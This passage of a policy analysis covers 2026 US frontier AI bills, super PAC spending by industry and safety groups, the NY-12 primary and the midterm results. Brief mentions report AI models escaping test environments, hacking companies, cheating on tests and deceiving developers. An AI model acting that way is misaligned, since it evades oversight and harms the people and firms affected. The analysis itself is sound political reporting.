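| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
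| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would in effect allow CAISI to forbid fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

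### Which harms moved legislators

Lawmakers who supported these bills mostly talked about incidents, weapons and hacking. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts", but none of the three sponsors mentioned extinction.

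State legislators used similar arguments. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called recent cases of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". The five sponsors of the laws in California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development that outsiders could verify, because they thought development was likely to move faster than governments. They published the statement on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so they were not reacting to the wave of news about extinction.

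The bills also set the threshold for catastrophe far below extinction. The FRONTIER Act (2026) counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. This is little evidence of what the sponsors fear. A law that applied only once everyone had died could not be enforced, and someone who wants to prevent extinction has good reason to regulate smaller disasters that could lead to it.

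Most lawmaking on AI addresses issues other than extinction risk. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists bills on financial fraud, labels for AI-made content that federal officials publish, and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Lieu himself is a sponsor of the fraud bill. In California, Newsom has signed laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography. A count of all AI bills would therefore greatly overstate political support for safety-focused organisations.

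Concerns about jobs, children and data centres do not explain well what the frontier bills contain. A legislator worried about teenagers or electricity prices has no need for limits on how fast models improve or reports on models that deceive their developers. Those concerns could still have made politicians more willing to regulate AI companies at all. But Hashim and colleagues point out that AI ranked only 22nd among voters' issues in September, and few members of Congress can therefore have feared losing their seats over it.

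Incidents explain the timing of the most ambitious federal bills much better than warnings do. Warnings of extinction were already well known in 2023, but the bills came only after Mythos and the Hugging Face breach. Incidents don't fully explain what the bills contain, since Congress could have responded with ordinary cybersecurity rules, as it has to many other hacks. It could choose proposals on audits, shutdown and loss of control because safety-focused organisations and their allies had been writing them since at least 2024.

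Critics see that influence as harmful, and Bareis and colleagues cite some who apply the distraction argument to bills such as SB 1047. California has also passed laws on chatbots and deepfakes, which suggests that any diversion was not complete, though nobody can say what the sponsors of bills like SB 1047 would have written instead.

### What the organisations gained

Governments gave some safety-focused organisations work soon after the warnings of 2023. The British taskforce's first partners, named that September, included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which later became METR. In 2024 the American institute hired Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC Evals' parent organisation, to lead its safety work. Such appointments give the field more influence, but the organisations lose experienced researchers.

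For most groups, the gain has been access to lawmakers. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored a state law, and Trahan and Obernolte changed a federal bill after listening to several other groups. One of their main changes was to override fewer state laws. Trahan's later revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, leaves stronger state laws in place. Unions and child safety campaigners also wanted this, so safety groups can claim only part of the credit.

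Auditing could bring in much more money. Developers need external auditors now because of the task force's deadline, and Dario Amodei has already named METR as his preferred evaluator. The July bill would create a permanent version of this arrangement, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Each of the largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

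This would create a steady income that doesn't depend on donors. It would also give verifiers a reason to please the companies that hire them, a problem Bullock also sees in Illinois. The July bill would, however, let the government license and oversee the verifiers. Commercial auditors could win most of the contracts instead of non-profits such as METR.

Some groups praising these bills have a stake in the outcome. Fathom, which welcomed the FRONTIER Act, promotes independent verification. The SAFE AI Act would offer outside evaluators less business, because government staff would do the testing. CAISI would probably have to recruit many of those staff from the same small pool of researchers.

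## Election money and political opposition

Legislators who vote for strict AI rules risk opposition from wealthy donors. In August 2025 a group of investors and technology executives started a fund to help candidates who preferred light rules and to defeat some who didn't. Donors who worry about AI safety soon had their own funds. By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the two sides together had spent close to $80 million.

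### How a super PAC works

Under American law, one person can give a candidate for Congress no more than a few thousand dollars per election. A super PAC can accept gifts of any size and spend the money on advertisements for or against a candidate, as long as it gives nothing to the candidate and doesn't plan the advertisements with the campaign. The investor Marc Andreessen faces the same limit as any other donor when he gives to a candidate, but he could also give $25 million to a super PAC. Super PACs have to report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Many also work alongside non-profits, which can usually keep their donors' names private.

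A super PAC can influence politicians without spending money on their races. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's committee, Fairshake, claimed credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, attributes much of the industry's power in Congress to legislators' fear that it will target them too. The advertisements often cover unrelated issues. Fortune (2026) reported that the technology industry's advertisements in the Illinois primaries rarely mentioned AI, so a voter could have seen dozens without learning what the donors wanted.

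### Two networks and their totals

Leading the Future is the AI industry's version of Fairshake. Its main donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money wasn't used on elections. The condition may have had little effect on total election spending if Anthropic's gift freed other donors' money for campaigning.

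Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily" without that support. If he is right, lobbying provoked the industry's campaign more than publicity did. The timing supports him, since Leading the Future appeared in a year when AI's risks had become less prominent in the news.

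The safety side had spent more by June, and its lead then grew. The June figures below are from Rogelberg, and most of the others are from Hashim and Irwin and from Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Safety groups and donors |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | Over $100m announced at launch | No overall total; Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7m |
| Spent by late June 2026 | $22m (includes similar groups) | Nearly $28m |
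| Spent by mid-October 2026 | $28.4m | $48m (includes individual donors) |
| Latest donations | None from July to September; Brockman withdrew a planned $25m | Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65m in October |

Several of these totals overlap. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million through its super PAC and non-profit, and some of that is already included in the $48 million that safety groups and donors spent. The $48 million also includes gifts from individuals, such as researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, which a count of super PAC spending would leave out. The size of the safety side's lead over Leading the Future is therefore uncertain, though only very large errors would reverse it.

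Leading the Future's income is even harder to establish. The network told NOTUS (2026) that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, a total that included affiliated non-profits. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the super PAC's official filings for 2025. By June 2026 the figure was over $75 million, according to KERA News (2026), and the group had also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which would not count as spending on congressional races.

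After the election, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported a total of $79 million from AI super PACs on both sides, across 68 House and Senate seats. The two mid-October figures add up to $76.4 million, but the close match is partly coincidence, because one includes individual donors and both stop three weeks before the election.

### The race in New York's 12th district

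More than a third of that $79 million was spent on one Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, in which Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million to help him, and Rogelberg puts the total from all safety super PACs at $19 million.

The industry side seems to have started the contest. Shortly before the vote, White found that a Leading the Future committee had spent $6.3 million on the race and a Public First committee about $3.5 million. By the end, the Public First committee had spent far more than the Leading the Future committee.

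Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote and had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of them. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Bores, but the winner also supports regulation. Public First spent more than that supporting Bores.

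Leading the Future may have wanted mainly to frighten other politicians. Kovacevich argues that one network was warning legislators that they will be attacked if they regulate AI without the industry's input, and the other was assuring them that they can count on help if they do. A legislator watching the Bores race could have drawn either conclusion, because a lot of money was spent attacking Bores and even more was spent helping him.

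Some of his supporters think the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, also wrote that Bores gained support after being attacked. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But little-known candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn who they are, and $19 million of spending in his favour must have helped. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the result cannot show how much he owed to the attacks on Bores.

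In this race, money spent against regulation also produced some of the attention to AI, rather than only following it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that industry groups had made AI more visible to voters by raising and spending so much to influence the debate.

### What the November results can show

Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates at the time of one CNBC report, and 25 of them had won their primaries. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost. These win rates mean little if the groups picked candidates who would have won anyway. White describes cryptocurrency groups doing this, with Fairshake in 2026 winning all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

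For the general election, Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. It even gave $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Its only large expense in a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Tomorrow Together, a new Democratic committee that favours regulating AI and data centres, won all six races it entered. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) presented this as a striking success in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, published in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which has an interest in that conclusion. However, they also said it was unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results.

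Six wins out of six isn't very surprising, because Democrats did so well that night. If each candidate had an independent 80% chance, all six would win about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The true chance was probably higher, because a national swing tends to move close races in the same direction. Stan also reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. If support for AI safety had been a large advantage, the Republicans Public First backed should have done noticeably better. Associated Press' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) blamed rising prices for the party's losses.

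Polls appear to differ widely on how much AI affected votes, probably because a voter can call ten things a major factor but has only one main reason. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI accounted for 1% of what drove people's votes, the lowest of all the options (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In a poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people named corruption and the cost of living. AI ranked 22nd among voters' issues in September, up from June, when Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39.

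Voters cared much more about data centres when they could vote on them directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in a Newsweek webinar a week after the election that Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed in these votes. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In Colorado, a committee funded by Trump attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres.

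People who opposed data centres cited electricity bills, water and the environment, among other reasons. In Cygnal's focus groups, participants called the buildings "soulless" and wondered why anyone needed more of them. Persily thought wider anxiety about AI influenced these views, and fear of extinction may be a small part of that anxiety. A few candidates raised the subject of extinction. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence, which he described as "the existential crisis of our time".

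No published study appears to have separated the effect of a candidate's position on AI from the effect of party. Researchers could compare Democrats who campaigned on AI safety with Democrats in similar districts who didn't, or do the same for Republicans. Until then, the results are good evidence that supporting AI rules was politically safe in 2026, but not that it won votes.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, but expects legislators to be less afraid of the industry's political committees in future. That could matter to safety groups, because legislators who already want to regulate AI don't need a reward from voters to act if nobody can credibly threaten to end their careers for it.

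### Why donors gave

Donors told Curi that their main motive was fear that the AI industry would silence candidates, rather than loyalty to a party or a particular policy. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, said he got involved after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when the cryptocurrency industry's money had pushed most candidates towards its positions. If politicians feel unable to speak because "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" will go after them, he said, "that motivates me to step in".

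The dates fit this account. Safety groups had spent nearly $28 million by late June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and well before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. About two thirds of that went to Bores, the candidate Leading the Future had attacked most heavily. Neither the breach nor the September warnings can explain this spending, which was probably more than half of the year's total.

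But Eliosoff would probably not have objected to Leading the Future if he had no strong views on AI. He is active in New York's effective altruism community, which has discussed AI catastrophe for many years, and he gives to candidates who seem open to taking AI risks seriously. He probably chose this cause because of his concern about AI, and gave when he did because of the industry's spending. The researchers at OpenAI and Redwood who donated also knew about extinction scenarios from their work, so newspaper stories don't seem to have converted any of these donors.

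Donors' statements are limited evidence. Curi's article names only a few people, and someone who fears extinction may find it easier to tell a reporter that corporate money is bad for democracy. Fear may also have influenced donors more in the autumn, when Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending in October and Public First gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's two AI safety bills. But political committees spend heavily in the last weeks before an election, so spending would probably have risen in the autumn even without any warnings.

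The effect of the warnings is easier to see in their opponents' losses. Brockman withdrew his second $25 million, more than twice what Guardrails Alliance raised, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. A representative of Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted giving money to Leading the Future. Curi writes that viral warnings of catastrophe, along with local anger about data centres, had made it awkward for politicians to accept the industry's money.

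### Attacks from the right and complaints from the left

Attention has also made safety groups a political target. Curi reported in October that Trump's allies had "opened a new front" against Anthropic and against safety advocates connected with effective altruism. This came soon after the September warnings and is a more direct consequence of publicity than Leading the Future, which had already existed for a year.

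David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, made this accusation most fully. He told Amodei and Sam Altman that if their unreleased models scared them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said that if they demanded regulation first, he would conclude their warnings were a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules an industry shapes for its own benefit) "or an election-season psyop". Vice President JD Vance agreed that companies building "Frankenstein" should stop before asking the government for rules (Hashim and colleagues quote both men).

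Sacks is right that no law prevents a company from slowing down alone. The usual reply is that a company that does so gives the lead to whoever cares least about safety. Barack Obama made a related point, writing that voluntary standards from "a handful of tech companies won't be enough". Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping.

The election spending doesn't fit a simple account of regulatory capture either. If strict rules suit the biggest AI companies, OpenAI's president, Brockman, had little reason to fund a campaign against a man who had helped write some. He may have hoped for a weaker national law that would suit OpenAI better, but then the charge of regulatory capture applies to Leading the Future at least as much as to its opponents. The charge fits Anthropic better than most safety donors, because Anthropic could gain from rules that burden its smaller rivals more, while Eliosoff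 and the researchers at Redwood could not.

On the "psyop" claim, the safety networks were buying advertisements months before the September warnings. Public First has an arm for each party, and Eliosoff gave to both. Most voters don't seem to share Sacks's suspicion. In a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. The attacks may have been more persuasive among Republicans, who were already less worried than Democrats about AI ending humanity.

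Guardrails Alliance has annoyed Democrats. It has spent $1.2 million opposing candidates supported by Leading the Future, which has backed more than 15 Democrats. Some in the party warned that attacking Democratic candidates could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. CHC BOLD PAC, which works to elect Hispanic Democrats, defended one target, Representative Jimmy Gomez, saying he had been fighting for AI safeguards.

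Shaunna Thomas, director of Guardrails Alliance, wanted the election to test whether candidates who take AI money and oppose real regulation lose because of it. She also said that Republican leaders' position on AI was unpopular and that Democrats should take advantage of this boldly. Democrats won by so much that Guardrails can't have cost them control of Congress, but in a closer year, losing a few seats could matter a great deal.

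Leading the Future made a different criticism, that AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. The group has an obvious interest in discouraging attacks on its own candidates, but its arithmetic is right. The morning after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats might end up with 56 seats, four short of 60. Safety groups that become known as part of the Democratic campaign against Trump would find it harder to persuade the four Republicans they would need.
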